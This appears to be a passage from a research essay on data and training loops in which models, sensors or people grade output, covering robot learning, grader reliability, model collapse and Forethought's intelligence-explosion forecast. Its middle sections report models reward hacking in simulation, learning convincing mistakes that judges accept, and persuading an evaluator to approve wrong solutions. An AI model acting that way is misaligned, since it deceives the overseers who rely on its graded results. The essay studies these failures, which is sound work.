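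More varied data can reduce the amount needed. In one experiment with handheld grippers, which record a person's movements without tying up a robot, four people collected enough data in an afternoon to train robots on two tasks. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with unfamiliar objects. Extra demonstrations in places the data already covered eventually stopped helping. The Toyota Research Institute found that a model already trained on other tasks needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new one.

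### The loop on a real robot

A robot that only imitates people is fragile because a small mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a bigger one. In the theoretical worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the error. If an expert also shows the robot what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to, it is possible to keep the error growing only in proportion to the task's length. This is a strong reason to let the robot try the task and to correct it as it goes.

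A typical loop has five steps.

1. The robot attempts the task with the current model, and a computer records what the cameras saw and what the robot did.
2. A sensor, a person or another model decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If an attempt is going wrong, an operator may take over by remote control, correct the mistake and hand control back.
4. Developers retrain the model on the new attempts and corrections, together with the older data.
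5. They compare the new model with the frozen previous version, using objects and places left out of training, and keep the new one only if it does better.

Developers also have to choose which attempts to use. In an example from *Physical AI*, a fleet of drawer-opening robots uploads every takeover and every pull that needed unusual force, but only a sample of the routine successes. Developers need to replace the test drawers from time to time, because if they keep choosing models by their results on the same drawers, they will gradually favor models that do well on those particular drawers.

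### When success is cheap to detect

*Physical AI* finds that these loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. The early large projects focused on grasping because a robot can detect without human help whether it is holding something. One project made over 800,000 grasp attempts with up to 14 robots. Another, QT-Opt, used over 580,000 attempts to train a model that picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

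A folded shirt is harder to grade, because someone has to decide whether the sleeves are straight enough. Models are starting to help with grading. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches a task and finds key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average timing error of just under a second. But recognising when a step has ended is easier than judging whether a robot has done the whole job well.

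Robots also need the scene reset between attempts, a problem that games and software largely avoid. A program can restore a damaged code repository instantly, but someone has to clean up a spilled coffee. Research cited in *Physical AI* found that resetting scenes, detecting success and keeping conditions stable still took a lot of work even when robots collected data on their own. For some tasks, a few extra human demonstrations helped more than many extra robot attempts.

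### Learning to fold shirts and build boxes

The company Physical Intelligence ran a complete loop on household and factory tasks. Its model, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, the developers added demonstrations of that task and then let the robot practise.

People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks, a second model learned to predict how much longer the robot would need to finish, with a large penalty for attempts that would fail. The developers used its predictions to grade individual movements. Suppose the model predicts 60 more seconds, and two seconds later it predicts 50. The robot is now eight seconds ahead of the first prediction, so the movement in between was good.

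The developers labelled each movement "positive" if the gain passed a threshold and "negative" if it didn't, except that human corrections always counted as positive. They trained the robot's model on all the movements with the labels attached, then ran it with the label set to "positive". This method also learns from poor attempts, which rejection sampling would have thrown away.

The table shows three tests, each with two rounds of practice.

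| Task | Attempts per round | Attempts with human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 | None | Over 90% success, with 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 960 | 360 | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, with twice as many boxes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 | None | 97% success |

The robot already did the first task well after the demonstrations, so practice mainly made it faster. The third task started with the shirt in a position that often caused the earlier model to fail, and practice almost eliminated those failures. On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding many kinds of clothing, training on the robot's own attempts and on corrections roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour.

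These attempts are far fewer than AlphaGo Zero's millions of games, but each one is slow. If every box attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed in testing, one round would have taken 160 robot-hours. The first round lowered the number of boxes finished per hour, and the gain came only after the second.

Amin and colleagues say the loop still relied on people to label the results, step in and reset the scene. They also warn that taking over from the robot disrupts an attempt, and that even expert operators correct it inconsistently and can do little to make it faster. Corrections helped the robot avoid large mistakes, and it refined the details through its own attempts.

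*BEE* (2026) tries to make better use of inconsistent corrections. It estimates which parts of a movement operators correct in the same way each time, keeps the robot close to the human example in those parts, and gives it more freedom in the rest. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, it succeeded in an average of 91.2% of attempts, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the same amount of practice data. It also needed the fewest interventions on each of the real tasks.

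### More robots, less waiting

Several robots can practise at once and send their attempts to a central computer, which retrains a shared model. *Physical AI* reports how long one such system, SOP, took to reach 80% success.

| Robots | Time to 80% success | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 254 minutes |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 288 minutes |

Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, but used about two-thirds more robot time in total. A fleet shortens the wait but doesn't make each attempt more informative. It can also strain the people supervising it, unless they have to step in less often. Another system, Sirius-Fleet, calls a person only when it predicts that a robot is about to fail, and these calls became rarer as the robots improved.

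### Practising in simulation

A simulator avoids most of the waiting. It computes how objects would move, resets them instantly and tracks every object's exact position, so success is easy to detect. A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and four-legged robots can learn to walk this way in minutes of computing time.

How well a skill learned in simulation carries over to a real robot depends on the task. According to *Physical AI*, walking skills learned entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder because the result depends on friction, bending and slipping, which simulators only approximate. A simulated part may slide into a hole where the real one would jam. Reinforcement learning can also exploit such errors, a form of reward hacking, for instance by pushing one object through another. Developers can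 catch some of these cases by replaying successful attempts in a more precise simulation.

Simulated data can still replace a lot of real data. MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new positions and keeping those that succeeded in simulation. In the InternData-A1 project, a model whose general training used only 630,000 simulated examples matched π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model trained largely on data from real robots. On four tasks with closely matched simulated and real versions, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were about as useful as 200 real ones. Tasks that depend more on touch would probably require more simulated examples to match the same number of real ones.

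People used to build most simulated scenes by hand, but AI agents can now do some of this work. In one test, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra watched videos of robot workspaces, built simulations of them and wrote programs to control the robots. It succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 programs also worked on the real robots. But on a broader benchmark, the best of nine agent systems rebuilt a scene well enough for the task to succeed in only 25.5% of cases, compared with 58.8% when people helped.

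### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action, often as video. Because it learns from recordings, developers don't have to write down the physics of cloth or liquids. DreamGen started from remote-control data for a single pick-and-place task, generated videos of a humanoid robot doing other things, and estimated the robot's movements in them. Training on the videos and estimated movements taught the robot 22 new behaviours.

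A world model trained on demonstrations tends to predict that whatever the robot tries will work, because demonstrations mostly show people succeeding. A robot practising inside it would receive credit for attempts that would fail in reality. One remedy is to train the world model on data from robots playing freely with objects, which includes many slips and collisions.

*VLAW* (2026) uses data from real attempts to improve the robot's model and the world model together over repeated rounds. It raised performance on several contact-heavy tasks, but the tests covered only five types of task, and the world model was accurate on those for which it had real data. Simulation of either kind therefore reduces the need for real attempts but doesn't remove it. Developers also need real attempts for testing, and they can't independently check a simulator against the attempts they used to tune it.

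### Robots at work

Most factory robots don't learn on the job. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Robots with learned skills are now moving into trials and limited use. Physical Intelligence had its robot make espresso for 13 hours straight, and used another version to assemble boxes for real packaging in a factory.

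Google DeepMind's robots have improved quickly. In July 2026 they were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. That November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more dexterous and reliable model. The Chinese outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with the earlier model, success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

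The company also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, while a second Google model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had brought large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real line (Song, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

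This is good evidence that developers can adapt a general robot model to a particular factory job within weeks. The robot's reliability is harder to judge because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. With 24 successes in 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, but with 960 in 1,000 the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%. It also matters what counts as one success. If the 96% success rate applies to single brackets and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time.

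Showing that the loop sustains itself would also take more than a single success rate. It would take results from several rounds in which robots trained on their own factory attempts and improved while people spent less time demonstrating, correcting and resetting. The weeks of extra training may have used human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts or both. Sorting brackets would suit this kind of loop fairly well, since a camera could probably check whether the right part was in each slot. But at 96% success, 1,000 attempts would provide only about 40 failures to learn from.

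## What decides whether a loop grows, stalls or degrades

A loop can slow down when it has too few failures to learn from. Other loops have slowed because the model learned to fool its grader, or because people still had to do part of every round. The table compares the seven cases.

| Domain | Seed data | Grader | What models took over, and when | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and formal proof | Go: the rules. AlphaProof: about a million problems | The rules of Go; Lean | Go: all the play (2017). Proof: formal statements and proofs (2024) | Supply problems; check that formal statements match the originals |
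| Image labelling | Public masks, then 4.3 million that people corrected | People, then models trained on their decisions | Drawing masks (2023); most checking (2025) | Repair failures; check video and unfamiliar kinds of image |
| Chat assistants | About 13,000 prompts with answers and 33,000 with rankings | Reward models and model judges | Scoring during training and some comparisons (2022) | Choose the principles; compare and read the final answers |
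| Written proofs | 17,503 contest problems; expert marks on a sample of proofs | A verifier trained on those marks | All marking in the last two training iterations (2025) | Supply problems; mark the main tests |
| Software and computer use | Public code with tests; recordings of people using computers | Tests; model judges for open-ended tasks | Planting and repairing bugs (2025); writing many tasks and checks (2026) | Design environments; close loopholes; review code |
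| Professional work | Expert tasks and rubrics | Models applying the rubrics | Applying rubrics and some drafting (2025–26) | Write and correct rubrics; judge finished work |
| Robotics | Up to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations | Mostly people; sensors for simple tasks | Part of the practice (2025) | Mark results; correct the robot; reset the scene |

### Which factor fits the order

Domains can be ranked by how long a loop keeps improving without people grading its output. This is a better measure than dates, because developers started on each domain at different times. Go and formal proof come first, and repairs to well-tested software probably come next. Image labelling and written proofs are somewhere in the middle, ahead of chat and professional work. Robotics comes last, except for simple tasks such as grasping.

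The amount of human seed data explains this order least well. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and went furthest, while Physical Intelligence began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and still had people marking each attempt. Cost explains the order slightly better, since developers can't afford an $86 expert review of every attempt at an office task. But self-rewarding chat models had almost stopped improving by their fourth round, even though a chat model's judgement costs less than a cent. Feedback speed doesn't fully explain the order either, because slow feedback holds back robots but chat models stall even with fast feedback.

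The grader's reliability best explains whether a loop grows, stalls or degrades, provided that reliability lasts while a model trains against the grader. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compiler or a Lean checker doesn't get worse at grading as the model improves. A grader that relies on the model's own confidence can get worse during training.

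Image labelling doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Meta's model checkers agreed with the majority of people only about 80% of the time, yet they took over most of the checking. It probably helped that individual people agreed with the majority no more often, that people kept fixing the failures, and that SAM 3 learned from accepted masks rather than being rewarded directly for high checker scores.

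Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors that usually occur together, because a fixed rule tends to be cheap, fast and reliable at once. Comparisons within a domain are more informative. In one grasping project, robots made over 580,000 attempts and could detect success themselves. When robots folded shirts, people had to judge the results, and the robots made only a few hundred attempts per round. Robots are slow at both tasks, so speed can't be the main reason for the difference, although shirts also take more work to reset.

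### The filter over several rounds

One round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, the grader's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its rate for wrong ones. If the retrained model reproduces what developers kept, and the grader doesn't change, the next round multiplies the odds by t/f again. After n rounds the odds are

p / (1 − p) × (t/f)ⁿ,

where p is the share of correct answers at the start. The table shows what happens to a model that begins with 20% correct.

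| t/f | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 36% | 46% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a more realistic version for reinforcement learning, in which each update moves the model only slightly towards the answers that scored well. In its simplest form, the share of correct answers changes at a rate proportional to

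(t − f) / σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where p is now the current share and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Accuracy rises if t is greater than f, drifts if they are equal, and falls if f is greater. As long as t is greater, grading errors slow the model down but don't lower the accuracy it eventually reaches. At t − f = 0.5, by the paper's estimate, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted change of direction when they added artificial grading errors to the training of a small Qwen model on Python tasks.

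Both versions imply that any grader better than chance will eventually take a model to 100%. Real loops stop well short of that.

### Why the gains run out

One reason is that averages hide the questions on which the grader favors wrong answers. Suppose t/f is 3 on 80% of questions but only 0.5 on the other 20%, where a common mistake looks more convincing than the right answer. Accuracy rises from 20% to 37%, 57% and 70% over three rounds, then levels off at 80% because the model almost always gets the other 20% of questions wrong.

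Code training provides some evidence of this pattern. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real test suites that let some faulty programs through. On average, the tests were well on the useful side of t = f, and training didn't increase the share of wrong answers the tests accepted. But close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable group of tasks.

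The grader's error rate can also rise as the generator learns which mistakes the grader accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (t) | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 65% | 91% |
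| t/f | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| All answers accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers actually correct | 21% | 20% |

At the starting ratio, the odds model predicts a rise to about 28% after one round. Instead, the trained model learned to make more convincing mistakes, which judges from other model families also accepted. A panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

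Telling the judge to recompute the solution didn't help; it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer cut that to about 1%. This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou had weakened the generator by making it answer without written reasoning, while the judge could reason freely and solved about 93% of the questions the generator got wrong. When the generator could reason too, it started at 84% accuracy and there was much less to exploit.

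A third reason is that the methods used to solve problems become less varied. In Rad and colleagues' model, training shifts probability towards whichever correct method was most common at the start, and the other correct methods disappear. A method that is rare on the current questions might be the one that works on harder ones.

### Measuring the gap

*Mind the Gap* shows how quickly a model can use up its advantage in judging. The paper measured this advantage by having each model score 128 of its own answers to every question.

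On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. Among larger models, the gain, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with pre-training compute. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check an answer against it.

The Sudoku result was less expected, because a finished grid is easy to check. On 4 × 4 puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 9%, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised that to 26%. Three smaller versions gained essentially nothing, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a particular model to check.

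The researchers then repeated the cycle on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. The models became more likely to answer correctly in one attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large batch of attempts, because they had become more consistent partly by losing rare correct answers.

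Replacing the verifier can reopen the gap. A more capable verifier widened it when the generator stayed the same. A more capable generator, checked by the same verifier, narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

### What happens without a filter

Repeatedly retraining a model on its own unfiltered output usually makes it worse, even though the odds model predicts no change without a filter. The model gets worse because each round starts from a limited sample. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare bird, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving the bird out. A model trained only on a sample without the bird can't recover the missing information.

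*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. Models first lose rare cases, and later their output has little variety or resemblance to the original data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a replacement dataset of the same size, and repeated the process over several generations. Without the original data, later models performed worse and began to write text that the first model would never have produced. Mixing in a random 10% of the original data each time kept the damage minor.

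Developers rarely throw away all their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data each round with adding new model output to everything collected so far. They trained small language models on children's stories and found that the error grew each round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept everything.

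Their mathematical analysis of a much simpler linear model shows why. If the first round's error is 1, replacing the data each round adds another 1, so the error reaches 10 after ten rounds. If developers keep all the data, each round's contribution shrinks with the square of the round number, and the total error never exceeds about 1.65. The larger quantity of data explains only part of the benefit. A purely synthetic dataset that grows at the same rate still has an error of about 2.9 after ten rounds, and the error keeps rising.

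Keeping the original data didn't fully prevent degradation in every experiment. A model that generated faces still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. Keeping the original data also doesn't make a model better than that data allows. Further improvement requires new information, which often comes from a grader.

### How good a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many wrong answers a filter can cope with. In a simplified problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, a trained model ends up always right if the generator's error rate is below

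1 / (1 + f/t)

and always wrong if it is above. With t/f = 3, the limit is 75%. At that point exactly half of the kept answers are wrong, and beyond it the wrong label is in the majority.

They also tried a harder problem, training a small model to compute eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). The model was right to within 1% on about 20% of matrices. For 60% of them, at least one of its 50 leading candidates was right, but choosing among those candidates by the model's own confidence gave a right answer for only 19%.

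Training a new model on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original dataset, produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. Results improved gradually as the filter got better, and the new model outperformed the generator once the filter accepted every correct answer and rejected roughly half of the wrong ones.

A stronger model did not necessarily select better training data. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on its own news summaries, selecting the summaries with Llama 2 worked well, but selecting them with a Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries was hardly better than choosing at random. Llama 2 did not improve purely from its own output, because the training also included many news articles that were not in its original training set.

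Over many rounds of filtering, the verifier's biases matter more than its strictness. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple statistical model that repeated filtering moves the generator towards the estimate built into the verifier. A stricter verifier changes how fast the generator moves but not where it ends up. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the digits deteriorated badly. The improvement came from information already in the verifier, so the early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is unbiased.

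### Loops with little or no human data

Several projects have tried to do without answer keys by having a model generate many answers and treating the most common one as correct. He et al. show that this multiplies the odds of the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

Researchers compared training on majority-vote answers with training on true answers, using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Majority voting did as well or slightly better at first, then accuracy fell while the model's reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of reward based on the model's own agreement or confidence, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained the model on 25 individual problems, using its confidence as the reward, it changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three. On the other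 22, it became more confident in its original answer.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that a model can get a perfect score for agreement by giving the same answer to every question. In its experiments, accuracy collapsed at about the time the reward jumped. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) adds that the collapse can spread from one task to another and gets worse with larger training sets. That fits He and colleagues' finding that training on a small set of problems was safer.

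A few known answers can keep a loop from degrading. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that, late in training, learned to persuade its evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of questions prevented this.

In other loops, a model also writes the questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one such loop, R-Zero, for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. One model writes questions of medium difficulty, and another trains on the answers it gives most often. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9. To measure how much was new in each round, they trained a small language model on the previous round's text and checked how well it predicted the new text. By round 3 it predicted the new text as well as the old, so the loop had run out of new material just before it stopped improving.

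Some loops improve or level off instead of degrading. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a small Llama model improved on every benchmark over nine generations, with smaller gains each time. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools without any human examples, smaller models often stopped improving within a few rounds.

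An outside grader removes one cause of failure. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes programming tasks and a computer checks them by running the code, so no person supplies examples. But a reliable check on answers doesn't guarantee useful questions. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) warns that a model that proposes tasks can adapt them in ways that amplify a solver's false rewards.

The best evidence that better questions can keep a loop going comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They used Lean to check proofs and gave one model with 7 billion parameters three roles:

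1. As the problem-maker, it writes an easier problem related to each theorem that it can't yet prove.
2. As the guide, it scores these problems for relevance and clarity.
3. As the solver, it attempts both the original theorems and the new problems, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.

The problem-maker gets the highest reward for clear, relevant problems that the solver can prove only rarely. When the researchers removed the guide, the problem-maker turned to convoluted problems, which also had low success rates. Eventually, over 80% of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", and these did little to help the solver with the real theorems.

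With the guide, the system kept improving for 200 rounds. It passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and eventually solved more of the 3,323 theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on those same theorems and attempted each one eight times per round, or 1,600 times over the full run. Human input also went beyond the starting theorems, as the researchers read the generated problems during a long trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

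### How often a model has to succeed

Several interviewees gave Barber and Denain a minimum success rate of 2–3% for a task. A looser alternative was at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with no successes may be impossible, so one founder wanted another person to solve such a task independently before it was used.

The lower limit depends on how many attempts a developer can run. At a 2% success rate, a batch of 8 attempts contains no success 85% of the time. This falls to 27% with 64 attempts and 8% with 128. More computing power therefore makes harder tasks usable, unless the success rate is exactly zero.

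One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model's success rate reaches about 70%. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the speed of learning with a perfect grader is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the success rate. Learning is fastest at 50%. It is still about three-quarters as fast at 70%, but only about a forty-fifth as fast at 2%. The formula therefore suggests that the reason to drop a task at 70% is mostly that the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain, and a developer with harder tasks available may get more from those.

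Developers can also help a model work up to tasks that are currently too hard for it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practice on the easier ones can help the model learn to solve the hardest. Bailey and colleagues' problem-maker does this automatically.

### The share of work left to people

A loop that learns well can still be slow if people do part of each round. If their steps take a share h of the total time and the number of people stays the same, speeding up everything else can multiply output by at most 1/h. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

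Image labelling for Meta's SAM 3 shows this limit. When people did all the checks and repairs, each image-phrase pair took an average of 50 seconds. When models did the checks, people still needed 23 seconds per pair, or 46% of the original time. Automating the checks could therefore increase throughput by at most 2.2 times, and in practice throughput roughly doubled.

In OpenAI's test of professional work, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. Even if the model worked instantly and made no mistakes, reviewing every result would limit the speedup to a factor of 3.7. The estimated speedup for GPT-5, which did make mistakes, was a factor of 1.12.

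The same arithmetic applies to any step that stays slow, including a robot's movements. It also explains why developers work so hard to remove the last of the human work. Reducing people's share from 50% to 40% raises the limit from 2 to 2.5, but reducing it from 10% to 1% raises the limit from 10 to 100.

### Sharp thresholds and gradual handovers

The mathematics has two thresholds. A model with a success rate of zero has nothing to learn from, and the direction of training depends on whether t is greater or less than f. But most useful graders are well away from t = f, and in the experiments, results change fairly smoothly on the useful side.

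*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied a grader's errors in code training. These are the best test scores the model reached when the grader made both kinds of error equally often.

| Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.892 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.899 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.869 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.851 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 |

The score changes little until the grader becomes nearly useless. In the last row, the grader's marks are no better than a coin toss, so the model can't have learned from them which answers are correct. The score of 0.781 probably reflects what the model could already do plus some practice with the required format. Each figure comes from a single random starting point, and because the figures are peaks, they don't show whether the model later got worse.

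Yi and colleagues also found that performance varied smoothly with the verifier's bias, its strictness and the amount of data, which they contrast with the jump that Feng and colleagues derived. The two results are compatible because the jump appears only with unlimited data and two possible labels, and Feng and colleagues' own experiments showed a smoother change.

Failures can be more abrupt than improvements. Models trained on majority votes improved for hundreds of steps, then quickly lost accuracy once they learned an easy way to make their answers match. I expect no equally sudden improvement, and none of the seven cases clearly shows one in the quality of a model's work.

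The amount of data can jump without a similar jump in the model's ability. The first Segment Anything model improved gradually over 11 rounds of retraining, while people helped to make about 10 million masks. The model then produced 1.1 billion masks without human help. It had become good enough for Meta to reduce the human share to zero, which removed the limit of 1/h.

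## Whether one domain's loop starts the others

Developers built most of these loops separately, each with its own tasks and grader. If a grader, a trained model's skills, or the learning method itself carried over from one loop to another, starting the second loop could take less human work. Experiments with small models show some transfer of graders and skills. The boldest predictions about AI progress depend on learning methods transferring, and the evidence for that is much less direct.

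### A mathematics grader without an answer key

Simple programs can compare numbers, but they often fail on long formulas with many equivalent forms. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta trained a model to grade such answers.

1. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 answers to each problem.
2. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, labels every answer correct or incorrect.
3. The researchers train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the grader. It reasons in writing, gives a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.
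4. The small model practises on 3,000 hard-to-check problems, with the grader's verdicts as its reward. The grader has no answer key at this stage.

The table shows the small model's scores after practising with different graders. The mathematics column is an average over five contests.

| Grader | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| A conventional reward model for mathematics | 36.1% | 16.2% |
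| The small model itself | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| The small model, trained as a grader | 37.8% | 15.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a grader | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The trained grader gave the best results, ahead of the model that had supplied its labels. But the small model practised only on mathematics, so its gain in physics shows that some of its skill carried over from mathematics, and is little evidence of whether the grader can judge physics. The small model also gained more in physics from grading itself than from either of the large untrained graders, so a better mathematics grader doesn't reliably lead to a larger gain in physics.

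Even within one subject, a grader can apparently learn to catch one model's mistakes without getting better at catching another's. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B as a grader on answers from a different model, the small model reached only 40.4% or 41.1%, slightly less than with an untrained grader. Training raised the larger grader's accuracy from 70% to 81%, but the small model's accuracy as a grader stayed at 57%.

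The paper also reports that the small model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 39.2% to 49.2% after practice on 1,000 chat prompts. However, the grader in that test was the small model itself, with no training in grading, so the result doesn't show that a mathematics grader works on chat. Whitehouse and colleagues leave that experiment for later.

### One grader for dozens of subjects

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They started from 638,000 university exam questions with expert-written answers. In the paper's 2025 version, they estimate that simple rules can check the answers to only 45.4% of such questions, compared with 60.3% in mathematics.

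The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model practise on 40,000 of the questions and used a model ten times larger to check whether each of its 160,000 answers matched the expert's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on those judgements. People labelled none of the training examples, but they checked a sample of 500 of the large model's judgements and mostly agreed with them.

The grader receives the question, the expert's answer and the last line of the model's answer. The reward is either its yes-or-no verdict or the probability it assigns to "yes", which allows partial credit in uncertain cases. In one set of experiments, a model that began at 15.0% reached 24.2% with rule-based grading, 27.3% with the new grader's yes-or-no verdicts and 31.2% with its probabilities. With an untrained grader of the same size, the score fell to 10.9%.

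As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained grader but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rules. The grader also beat the rules by about ten percentage points on two other collections of questions, whose answers came from web users and language models.

These gains are useful, but the grader mainly checks whether two short answers mean the same thing. The experts' answers average about four words and contain the medical or legal knowledge that the grader would otherwise need. The large model that labelled the grader's training data also scored the final test, so the scores may favour a model trained with that grader. Su and colleagues leave longer answers, such as olympiad proofs, to future work.

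Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the move from checkable to uncheckable work more directly. They trained a grader on labels from Lean, a formal proof checker, but it helped only a little in picking out correct written proofs. In all three projects, a stronger model or a formal checker supplied the labels. The company with the best model has no stronger model to use, so it has only the checker.

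### Forethought: better learning methods will remove the need

A learning method that needed far less data would let developers enter new domains without building a large loop for each. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that automated AI research will probably find such a method. In the essay's forecast, AI would first match people at AI research, and then improve AI software very quickly inside data centres, a phase the essay calls a software intelligence explosion. After that, AI would learn the jobs in the rest of the economy.

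Forethought accepts the common objection that today's learning methods would need millions of recorded examples of every job, but argues that automated researchers would replace those methods. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. A method that learned as efficiently as people do could pick up a job from messy records of people doing it. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the records would cover over 300 years of experience.

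The essay grants that two things will slow the process. One is a ceiling on data quality. Developers currently improve their data by filtering it, paying experts and building tasks from human-written software. These methods all rely on existing human skill, so to go beyond the level of the best people, AI has to construct better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.

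The other is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A technique that an AI invents has no such literature, so the next model may be worse at using it than at using older ones. The AI can write its own tutorials, but it would have to write a great many, because current models learn poorly from a few examples.

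Forethought expects these handicaps to slow every step by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each would still be faster than the last. This conclusion depends on the proportion staying roughly constant. If each level of quality were harder to construct than the one below, so that the multiplier grew from 1.5 to 2.25 and then to about 3.4, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

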